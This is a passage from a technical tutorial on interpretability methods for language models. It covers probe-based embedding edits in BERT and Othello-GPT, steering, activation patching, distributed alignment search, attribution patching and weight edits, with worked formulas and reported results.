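As grammar also predicts, the edits made no significant difference when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. Edits along random directions did not reproduce the pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, but less strongly. A probe could detect the property at every layer, but only edits in the middle layers changed the verb probabilities as predicted. Even after those edits, BERT gave the right verb most of the probability.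 Ravfogel and colleagues warn against reading too much into failed edits, because linear directions can miss part of what later layers use.

### Othello-GPT

The board game Othello allows a much stricter test. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Anyone can therefore use the rules to calculate how changing the colour of one disc affects which moves are legal.

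Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style model called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It has eight layers and embeddings of 512 numbers. Its input is a list of moves such as "E6", from a vocabulary of 60, with no information about the board or the rules. Its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers also trained a second copy without the games that begin with one of the opening moves, which make up a quarter of all possible games. The second copy's error rate was still 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the performance.

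They then trained probes to read each tile's state (black, white or empty) from the embedding of the latest move. Linear probes got at least 20% of tiles wrong at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer. Probes of the same kind got at least 25% wrong on a network with random weights, so the probes' capacity alone doesn't explain their accuracy on Othello-GPT.

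To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers chose one tile and changed the embedding until the nonlinear probe gave the tile a different state. Each step of the edit was

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\big(p(h), B'\big)}{\partial h}$$

where *p*(*h*) is the probe's output, *B′* is the board with that tile changed, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. This resembles training a probe, except that the probe's weights stay fixed and the embedding changes.

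The tests covered 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. For a changed board with eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the model's eight most probable moves. They counted as errors the illegal moves on this list and the legal moves missing from it. Without the edit, the model averaged 2.68 errors for reachable boards and 2.59 for unreachable ones. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. Every illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so any list with an error has at least two. The list was therefore exactly right for at least 94% of reachable boards and 97% of unreachable ones.

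Damage to the embedding could hardly produce the right set of moves so often. The unreachable boards are especially informative because they never appear in the training games, so the model must have computed the legal moves from the board encoded in its embedding. Li and colleagues also changed each tile in turn and recorded how much the probability of the model's preferred move fell. The tiles that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In a second model, trained on tournament games, many other tiles mattered too, as expected if that model had learned some strategy.

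### Repeating the edit at later layers

These results required editing the latest move's embedding after the fourth layer and again after every later layer. In one example, the researchers changed a tile's colour at the fifth layer, but a probe on the sixth layer's embedding found the original colour again. They repeated the edit, and after a few more layers the model stopped restoring the original colour. Repeated edits are needed partly because attention heads in later layers still take information from the embeddings of earlier moves, which the edit doesn't change. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, also found that they had to edit enough layers. They suggest that older information remains in the embedding, or that later components compensate as they do after an ablation.

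When Li and colleagues edited only the deepest layers, the probe's reading changed but the predicted moves mostly did not. So although the edit is repeated up to the last layer, where it could change the logits directly, its full effect depends on the layers in between computing new moves from the edited board. Starting the edits too early also made the results worse, probably because the first layers don't yet encode the board reliably.

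### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues found a linear one by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Accuracy rose from 75% with the old labels to 99.6%.

Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is +1 when a disc belongs to the current player and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then has +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The coordinate averages close to 0 over both players' turns for both colours, so a linear probe can't use it to tell black discs from white ones, although the probe can still recognise empty tiles. A nonlinear probe can tell the colours apart by combining the coordinate with information about whose turn it is.

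The new labels also made the edit much simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the embedding at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. Adding the "empty" direction, which should erase a disc from the board, reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

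The original edits worked even though their labels didn't match the model's own coding, because on any given turn "black" translates directly into "mine" or "yours". A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model encodes the variable the way the experimenter labelled it. Similarly, a representation isn't necessarily nonlinear if linear probes fail with the most obvious labels. Nanda and colleagues doubt that there is always one natural choice of variable. For example, a network that computes gravity might encode the square of a distance, which is a nonlinear function of distance but is also the quantity in Newton's formula.

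Later work suggests that the model relies only partly on its board representation to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues noticed that, late in the game, correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. Editing the board representation still worked at that stage, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model may combine several mechanisms.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that compute moves from the board. In the sixth layer, short rules about the board accounted for most of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They zero-ablated the neurons that respond to one pattern, such as a diagonal line of discs that makes a particular move legal. Excluding tiles near the centre, ablating them lowered the move's logit by 1.85 when that pattern made the move legal and by 0.68 when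 a different pattern did. But the move's probability rarely collapsed, and they conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

### Layer, position and strength

In general, the best layer for an edit is late enough for the embedding to encode the property and early enough for the remaining layers to use it. A probe can help with the first condition but not the second, as the AlterRep results show, so experimenters usually try every layer. They should report all the results or confirm the best layer on new sentences, since the best of 24 layers may look good by chance.

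The position to edit depends on where the model uses the property. For verb agreement, one candidate is the token where the model predicts the verb, which Ravfogel and colleagues edited. Giulianelli and colleagues chose the subject because they had found the fault there. Tucker and colleagues used a probe for a whole sentence's structure, which requires changing the embeddings of many words.

Strength is harder to choose, because the same α can be a large change in one model and a small one in another. A more comparable measure is the length of the change relative to the length of the embedding:

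$$\frac{\lVert h'-h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

How much an added vector changes an embedding depends on their relative lengths. A vector of length 5 changes an embedding of length 100 by 5%, but an embedding of length 10 by 50%. If the property lies along a single direction, the experimenter can base the strength of the edit on ordinary sentences, using the formula for ablating a direction with *m* set to the average coordinate in sentences with plural subjects. If the verb changes only when the coordinate is pushed far beyond this average, the edit is poor evidence about ordinary processing, since it may take the model outside its natural distribution.

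### Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Steering uses the same edit as in Othello-GPT, *h′* = *h* + α*v*, but to change what the model writes. The researcher applies it while the model is writing. To make the model write about coffee, the researcher can set *v* to the model's mean embedding on texts that mention coffee minus its mean embedding on similar texts that don't.

A sparse autoencoder supplies many such vectors at once, one for each feature it has learned. Changing the value of feature *i* from *z*ᵢ to *z*ᵢ′ gives

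$$h' = \hat{h} + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$$

where *ĥ* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the embedding and *d*ᵢ is the feature's direction. The second term is ordinary steering. The first introduces an error, because *ĥ* never matches *h* exactly, so the embedding changes even if the feature does not. An experimenter can avoid this error by adding only the second term to the original embedding.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared these methods on four models with up to 8 billion weights. They tried to make the models mention one of ten topics, such as coffee or yoga, in response to open-ended prompts. As they made the edits stronger, the success rate rose and then levelled off, while the text became less coherent. With a steering vector for yoga, a change of 0.6 times the embedding's length produced a passable answer about practising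 yoga. On another prompt, a change of 1.3 times its length made the model repeat "initially" over and over, damaging the text without making the topic more prominent. Asking the model to write about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the edits.

The "logit lens" needed the weakest edits. It treats every token in the vocabulary as a feature and takes each feature's direction from the model's final matrix. Editing along the direction for "coffee" raises that word's score by construction, so the edit's success is little evidence that the model represents coffee. Probes and steering vectors needed larger edits. The probes had all reached 100% accuracy on test sentences, but Bhalla and colleagues think the probes often relied on accidental correlations in the training texts. The sparse autoencoders' labels were sometimes wrong, as when a feature labelled as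 references to coffee encoded beans.

The directions from sparse autoencoders were also nearly perpendicular to those from the logit lens, even when both made the model mention the topic. Very different changes to an embedding can therefore have the same visible effect, so finding one that works does not necessarily reveal how the model represents the topic.

### Completeness and selectivity

A counterfactual edit can fail by changing the intended property too little or by changing other properties too much. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in BERT, using sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The edits were meant to change or remove the grammatical number of "boy" and leave that of "keys" alone. The researchers checked the results with validation probes trained on separate sentences in which the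 two nouns' numbers were statistically independent.

Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output is to the intended one. If the edit should write in "plural", completeness is the probability *p* that the probe gives to "plural". If the edit should remove number, the probe should give each value 50%, and the score is

$$C = 1 - 2\,\lvert p - 0.5\rvert$$

Selectivity compares a validation probe's output for the second noun before and after the edit:

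$$S = 1 - \frac{\lvert q'-q\rvert}{\max(q,\,1-q)}$$

Here *q* and *q′* are the probabilities that the probe gives to "plural", and the denominator is the largest change possible. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. The researchers average both scores over the test sentences and combine them in a harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

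The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so an edit that does nothing scores low despite its perfect selectivity. The table gives the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at the strength where it is most reliable.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Writes a value along linear directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Writes a value with one gradient step | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
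| AutoAttack | Writes a value with a set of gradient attacks | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Writes a value with repeated gradient steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes linear directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes a linear subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The three gradient methods, which all use nonlinear probes, were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number nonlinearly at first and more linearly near the output. But a different choice of variable might make the earlier layers look linear too, as it did for Othello-GPT.

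They also measured how edits to the last layer affected BERT's answers. Without edits, BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time. After most AlterRep edits it almost always chose the wrong one, as it should if the edit had reversed the subject's number. The removal methods reduced accuracy less, but this is partly expected and doesn't by itself mean the edits were worse. Without any information about number, BERT would be right about half the time by guessing, or 70% of the time by always choosing the singular, since 70% of the subjects were singular.

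### Why removal scored so low

AlterRep and INLP used the same probes in this study, so the directions can't explain why AlterRep scored 1.00 for completeness and INLP scored 0.33. Canby and colleagues propose that the problem is the idea of removal. Changing "boy" to plural corresponds to a real sentence, the one with "boys", but they argue that no English sentence has a subject whose number is "nullified". A validation probe therefore wasn't trained on anything like the erased embedding, and its output may be unreliable.

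A simpler explanation is that overwriting a signal is easier than deleting it. Suppose a linear validation probe's score for singular over plural is 62, with 60 coming from the directions INLP found and 2 from directions it missed. INLP removes the 60 and leaves the 2, so the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 88%, and completeness is only 0.24. AlterRep with α = 0.1, its most reliable strength in the last layer, replaces the 60 with −6. The total is then −4, so the probe gives "plural" a probability of 98%, and completeness for this counterfactual edit is 0.98 despite the same leftover signal.

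The results at strength 0.1 also count against the proposed explanation. This strength shrinks the coordinates for number to a tenth of their usual size, which is probably almost as unusual as setting them to zero, yet the validation probes still worked on the edited embeddings. The removal methods also scored higher for completeness when the researchers used linear validation probes instead of nonlinear ones, which suggests that the nonlinear probes were partly detecting information that linear removal had left behind.

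English also has subjects that can be singular or plural. "The sheep" can take either verb form, and so can the sentences about the boy and the dog that Tucker and colleagues used. Validation probes could be run on embeddings from such sentences. If they gave probabilities near 50% for these embeddings but not for erased ones, the erased embeddings would differ in some other way from natural cases of unspecified number. If the probes were confident even about "the sheep", low completeness would reflect the probes' behavior more than how well number was removed.

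The study covers one small model from 2018 and one task with two properties. Its selectivity scores measure only whether the edit disturbed the number of a neighbouring noun, so an edit could score well and still change tense or meaning. The researchers tested INLP and RLACE but not LEACE, which alters embeddings less. They measured the effect on BERT's answers only for edits to the last layer, which is followed only by the output stage. The ranking for earlier layers is therefore based only on probes, and it is unknown whether the gradient edits that scored best there would also have changed the verb in BERT's answers.

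## Copying internal states between runs

AlterRep and the edits to Othello-GPT build the new value from a probe, so the experimenter has to decide how strong to make it. Patching avoids this decision by taking the value from another run of the same model. The steps for the agreement example are:

1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The boys with the keys", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the target prompt, "The boy with the keys", and record the logit difference, which is 3.
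3. Choose a site, such as the output of one attention head at the last token.
4. Run the target prompt again and overwrite the activation at that site with the saved one.
5. Let the rest of the model compute from there.
6. Score the result as a share of the full change from 3 to −3.

Experimenters usually repeat steps 3 to 6 for every head, or for every layer and token. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. Patching has several other names, including "interchange intervention" and "causal tracing". Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term "causal tracing", because some researchers use it only for the version with random noise.

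### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour under study "clean" and the other one "corrupted". Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether it restores the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether it breaks the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to separate necessity from sufficiency, and the same gates show how copying in the two directions can give different results. Components A and B send signals to a third component, C, and only C affects the output directly.

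| Circuit | Experiment | Patching A or B alone | Patching C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C needs both signals (AND) | Denoising | No effect | Restores the behaviour |
| C needs both signals (AND) | Noising | Breaks the behaviour | Breaks the behaviour |
| C needs either signal (OR) | Denoising | Restores the behaviour | Restores the behaviour |
| C needs either signal (OR) | Noising | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |

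Denoising alone would find only C in the AND circuit, and noising alone would find only C in the OR circuit, because the unpatched signal can decide the outcome. Transformers contain both kinds of structure. A head that relies on an earlier head's output works like an AND gate, and redundant heads work like an OR gate.

### How far the two directions differ

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this disagreement in real models. Let *Y*(*p*, *m*) be the logit difference when the model runs on prompt *p* with one component's activation taken from prompt *m*, and let *c* and *r* stand for the clean and corrupted prompts. Then

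$$\underbrace{Y(c,c)-Y(c,r)}_{\text{noising}}=\underbrace{Y(r,c)-Y(r,r)}_{\text{denoising}}+\mathrm{INT}$$

INT, the interaction effect, is the difference between the two results. If *Y* is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't, component A has an interaction effect of 1 in the AND circuit and −1 in the OR circuit. A positive value means the component matters more when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt.

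Interaction arises because patching changes one component while the rest of the embedding still comes from the target prompt, and later layers respond to the combination. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{INT}=\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B$$

Here δ*_M* is the difference between the component's outputs in the two runs, and δ*_B* is the difference in everything that bypasses the component. The matrix *H̄* is the average curvature of the later layers' response. If that response is linear, there is no interaction. With constant curvature, doubling both differences quadruples the interaction.

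Noising and denoising should therefore agree best when the prompts are similar. On verb agreement, where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked GPT-2's attention heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. When the task was choosing between two names, the correlation was 0.919 if the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 if it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15.

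Noising and denoising can rank the same head very differently. With the unrelated names, one name mover head had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads (2.575) but only the twelfth-largest noising effect (0.294). Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. The known circuit has 26 heads, and all nine ranked in the top 26 by noising effect, but only one did by denoising effect. The corrupted prompt has three other names and no repetition, so restoring one of these heads gives later heads little information they can use.

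Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure", but this depends on which prompt the researcher calls clean. In the agreement example, either sentence could be the clean one, and swapping the labels turns noising into denoising. It seems safer to run both and report the gap between their effects, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues also consider informative about the component. Choosing very similar prompts shrinks the gap but can hide part of the mechanism. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, none of the four "induction heads", which help detect the repetition, ranked in the top 26 under noising. One of them had ranked second when the corrupted prompt used unrelated names.

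Components also interact when an experimenter patches several at once. Noising the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit was intact, but lowered it by 1.08 once the circuit was noised. An experimenter therefore can't predict the effect of patching a set of heads by adding up the scores for single heads.

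These results also complicate the comparison with logic gates. Four of the "backup" heads in this circuit behave much like name movers and have negative interaction effects, as redundant components should. But three of them had about the same effect whether or not the researchers had ablated the name movers. Another backup head had an interaction effect close to zero, yet it did take over after the ablation, when its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The interaction effect of a single head doesn't show which other heads it depends on or replaces.

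### From whole layers to single paths

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with whole layer embeddings and then moving to smaller units. Copying the whole embedding at one token transfers everything the model has computed there, so it shows where the relevant information is, but not which part of the embedding holds it. In the agreement example, patching at "boy" in early layers should change the verb, and patching at "keys" should change it in layers after attention heads have moved the subject's number there.

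*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used this kind of patching to study rhyme in models with up to 70 billion weights. The model continued a couplet whose first line ended in "fright". The researchers copied in an embedding from a version ending in "fear" and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear", as "someone would appear" does. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, copying the rhyme word's embedding worked up to 86% of the time, while copying the line break's embedding had no clear effect. Copying the line break's embedding worked 63% of the time at layer 33 of the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3, but never in the Gemma 3 versions with 4 and 12 billion weights.

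The largest Gemma model therefore seems to carry the rhyme forward to the line break, whereas Llama probably gets it from the rhyme word. The failure at Llama's line break shows only that Llama doesn't depend on that token for the rhyme, so it may still plan the rhyme. The comparison across token positions used just five pairs of prompts, and the 63% is probably a little too high because it comes from the best layer.

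Choosing the site on separate data avoids that last problem. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) used 128 calibration questions to choose one layer for the token that states the score loss for seeking help and one for the last token of the prompt. It then patched these sites in both directions on 512 new questions. It also tested random changes of the same size, and replaced activations with themselves, which should have no effect.

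For single heads, the results depend on which word differs between the prompts. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three name mover heads. When they corrupted the two names where they first appear, they found all three with almost every version of the method. Zhang and Nanda also tested the common practice of patching several adjacent layers together. On factual prompts corrupted with noise, the peak effect of patching five MLPs together was 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. A sharp peak from patching several layers together therefore needn't mean that any one of them is important, and Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

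Path patching changes only the signal sent from one component to another, whereas patching head A normally changes the input of every later component. To patch only the path from A to head B, the experimenter gives B the input it would have had with A's output from the source run, while all other components receive A's output from the target run. Path patching can distinguish the case where A affects the output only through B from the case where A affects the output directly and B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens its effect. These cases look the same under ordinary patching, but patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

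The source run can come from a different model. *Weight Patching* (2026) copies activations from a specialised model into the base model on the same prompt, to find where the specialised behaviour takes effect.

### Copying part of an embedding

An experimenter can also copy only the part of an embedding that lies along one direction *u*. This is the edit for ablating a direction, with the source embedding's coordinate as the replacement value. For a target embedding *h*ₜ and a source embedding *h*ₛ, it gives

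$$h' = h_t + \big(h_s\cdot u - h_t\cdot u\big)\,u$$

Suppose the target state is *h*ₜ = (1, 3), the source state is *h*ₛ = (5, 1) and the direction is *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The target's coordinate along *u* is 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0, and the source's is 3.0 + 0.8 = 3.8. The edit multiplies *u* by the difference, 0.8, and adds the result, (0.48, 0.64), to *h*ₜ, which gives *h*′ = (1.48, 3.64).

The patched embedding has the source's coordinate along *u* and keeps the target's perpendicular coordinate of 1.0. Copying the whole embedding would change the perpendicular coordinate to −3.4 and move the embedding by about 4.5 instead of 0.8. Subspace patching copies the coordinates along several directions at once. It is the right way to test a claim such as "these directions encode the subject's number", but the experimenter has to know which directions to copy.

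### Testing a hypothesised algorithm

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) finds the directions by starting from an algorithm that the network might implement. The method is based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network's internal state. If the match is correct, copying the variable's value between two runs of the algorithm should change the algorithm's answer in the same way that copying the matching part between two runs of the network changes the network's answer.

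One example is a tiny network that computes "*p* and *q*", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its hidden values are *h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q* and *h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*, and it outputs 1 when *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 1.8. The output is correct for all four combinations of *p* and *q*.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the algorithm stores *p* and *q* separately and that *h*₁ stores *p*. With (0, 1) as the target and (1, 1) as the source, copying *p* in the algorithm gives "true and true", so the output should be "true". Copying *h*₁ in the network changes it from −0.34 to 0.60, but the sum is then only 1.54. The network still outputs "false", so the hypothesis fails for *h*₁.

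Copying succeeds after a change of coordinates. The hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating them back recovers *p* and *q* as separate coordinates. If the experimenter copies the *p* coordinate and then rotates forward again, the hidden values become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The network stores *p* and *q* separately, but in directions that don't line up with its neurons.

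In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. For a target *t* and a source *s*, the edit is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(Rh_s)_{1..k},\ (Rh_t)_{k+1..d}\big]$$

The rotation *R* puts the variable in the first *k* of *d* coordinates. The edit takes these from the source and the rest from the target, then rotates the result back. Training minimises

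$$\sum_{t,\,s}\mathrm{CE}\big(N(t;h'),\ A(t,s)\big)$$

where *N*(*t*; *h*′) is the network's output after the edit, *A*(*t*, *s*) is the algorithm's answer after the corresponding swap, and CE is cross-entropy. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as patching in a transformed basis, with some coordinates left over for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. The experimenter still has to choose *k*. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it by giving each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it comes from the source.

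Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of target and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect on both. In practice, researchers test a sample of these interventions.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects both match or both don't. The natural algorithm first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. DAS found directions in the first layer that fitted this algorithm with a score of 1.00, while the best fit using groups of individual neurons scored 0.73. An algorithm that stored only the identity of the first object scored at most 0.55, close to the 0.50 expected by chance. These scores were measured on the same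 data used to train the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high.

A second experiment shows that even a perfect score can fail to establish what a representation contains. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to judge, for example, that "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", and that a negation reverses the relation. DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word entails the second", again scoring 1.00. But the researchers could split this subspace into a part for each word, with a score of 0.98, so BERT had apparently stored the two words together and worked out the relation later. In the first network, the same test failed to split the "pair matches" variable into object identities, which supports the original interpretation of that variable. DAS could also raise the score on an untrained network if its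 hidden layer was large enough, so a high score may not reflect anything the network has learned.

### How language models track a changing state

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used patching to test which algorithm their models had learned. They trained the models on sequences of up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects, and the models had to give the order of the objects after each shuffle. Many other state-tracking problems, such as evaluating logical expressions, can be converted into the five-object version.

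The researchers compared four algorithms. Two of them rely on the fact that shuffles can be combined in any grouping as long as their order stays the same. A model can therefore combine neighbouring pairs in one layer, pairs of pairs in the next, and so on, which takes about seven layers for 100 shuffles. The fourth algorithm also uses parity, which is whether it takes an even or odd number of two-object swaps to produce a given order.

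The researchers used prefix patching to tell the algorithms apart, since each should produce a different pattern of results. They took a clean sequence and a corrupted one that differed only in the first shuffle, and ran the model on the corrupted one. At a chosen layer, they replaced the embeddings of all tokens up to position *t* with those from the clean run. If this restores the clean answer, those tokens still hold information about the first shuffle that later layers will use. If it has no effect, the information has already moved to later tokens.

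| Algorithm | How it combines shuffles | Prefix needed to restore the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One more shuffle in each layer | Grows by one token per layer |
| Parallel | All of them within a fixed number of layers | Short at first, then the whole sequence |
| Associative | Blocks that double in length | Doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative | Parity in parallel, the rest in doubling blocks | Doubles for a partial recovery, but soon the whole sequence for a full one |

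The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative pattern and the other the parity-associative one. Some models that differed only in the order of their training data ended up in different groups. The absence of the sequential algorithm is unsurprising for long sequences, because the main model, Pythia-160M, has 12 layers and could handle only about 12 shuffles at one per layer. The absence of the parallel algorithm is more informative, because in theory a fixed number of layers is enough for three objects.

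In further patching of the parity-associative models, pairs of sequences whose final orders had the same parity gave the doubling pattern, while pairs with opposite parity gave a pattern close to the parallel one. This suggests that these models computed parity in roughly layers 3 to 5 and the rest of the answer separately. In the associative models, both kinds of pair gave the doubling pattern.

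Other methods divided the models in the same way:

- **Probes.** In both groups, probes could read the final order for much longer sequences at each deeper layer. Parity was readable early in the parity-associative models, but only at the last layer or not at all in the associative ones.
- **Attention.** The parity-associative models had early heads that attended mainly to shuffles with odd parity. With three objects, the strongest such head did so over 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the strongest in an associative model.
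- **Errors.** On sequences longer than those in training, the parity-associative models kept getting the parity right after they had begun to get the order wrong. In the associative models, both failed at the same length.

Training the models to predict parity first pushed them towards the parity-associative algorithm, as one would expect if parity is a separate step.

Li and colleagues treat the patterns as necessary but not sufficient evidence for each algorithm. Prefix patching shows where information about the first shuffle has moved, but not that the model stores it as the combined effect of a block of shuffles. Copying one block's result between runs, with DAS, for example, would test this more directly. The study also leaves open whether models use either algorithm to follow events described in ordinary language.

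### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching every component separately is expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If *M* is the score and *a*ₛ and *a*ₜ are a component's activations in the source and target runs, the estimate is

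$$\hat\Delta = (a_s-a_t)\cdot\nabla_a M$$

with the gradient taken in the target run. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give an estimate for every component on one pair of prompts.

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, but attention can be far from linear. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's attention score is higher by 6. The first token then receives 99.75% of the attention. If patching removes the difference, its share falls to 50%, a drop of about 50 percentage points. But the slope at the starting point is only about 0.25 percentage points per unit of attention score, so the linear estimate is a drop of about 1.5 points. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

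They found a second problem in components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component adds 2 to the score directly and subtracts 1.6 through later components, its true effect is 0.4. If the indirect effect is wrongly estimated as −2, the total effect appears to be zero. To fix this, they repeat the backward pass, removing a different layer's gradient each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

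In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network. If δ is the change in the activation and *H* is the curvature of the score with respect to it, the main missing term is ½δᵀ*H*δ. Like the interaction effect, this term grows with the distance between the runs and vanishes when later layers respond linearly. Calculating it takes only one extra backward pass. For larger changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into several small steps and correct each one.

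The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With a five-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two names | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, two names | 22.3% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two names | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 56.9% |

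The correction works well for names in two of the three models but barely helps with factual recall, where the errors are largest. In Pythia, correcting in a single step more than doubled the error, to 47.5%. Zhang and Wang scored the runs by the log-probability of the right answer. The usual measure, the logit difference, generally responds more linearly, so it might give smaller errors.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to shortlist components, then actually patching those components. This removes false positives but can't recover a component left off the shortlist. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction raised its attribution ranking to 12th.

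Zhang and Wang also use the size of the missing term, relative to the estimate, to flag components whose estimates may be inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, their recommended threshold flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of those with errors above 50%, although most flagged components had smaller errors. Kramár and colleagues instead patch random groups of the components left off the shortlist, which puts a statistical limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be.

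## Testing by changing the weights

The experiments so far have edited activations. A change to the weights applies to every prompt and every token, so it tests a broader claim. Patching one attention head at "keys" tests whether the head delivers the subject's number in that sentence. Changing the head's output matrix tests whether the matrix does this wherever the model uses it. The experimenter can then run the edited model on unrelated text to see what else has changed. However, the experimenter cannot confine a weight edit to one token. The edit also alters what the head does at "boy", so a wrong verb might result from the change there rather than at "keys".

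The crudest way to edit weights is to set them to zero. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) scored each weight's importance for a language by multiplying its value by the size of its accumulated gradient. Zeroing a core of weights that the languages share raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by several orders of magnitude. Zeroing weights specific to one language did more selective damage. The selective damage is more informative, because the core weights were chosen for their influence on the loss, so zeroing them was bound to raise perplexity.

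### Removing a direction from the weights

Some weight edits do exactly the same thing as ablating a direction. Every attention head and MLP ends in a matrix *W* that writes to the layer embedding. If *z* is the component's internal activation and *b* its bias, the component adds *Wz* + *b*. Removing the unit direction *u* from this output gives

$$(I-uu^{\top})(Wz+b) = \big[(I-uu^{\top})W\big]z + (I-uu^{\top})b$$

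The left side is an edit to an activation. The right side is the output of an unedited run in a model with a new matrix and a new bias.

For example, take *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and a small *W*:

$$I-uu^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix},\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad (I-uu^{\top})W=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.8\\-0.6&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

With *z* = (1, 2) and no bias, the original component writes (4, 7), whose coordinate along *u* is 8. Subtracting 8 times *u* leaves (−0.8, 0.6). The new matrix gives the same result directly. Both of its columns are multiples of (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to *u*, so the matrix cannot write along *u* for any input.

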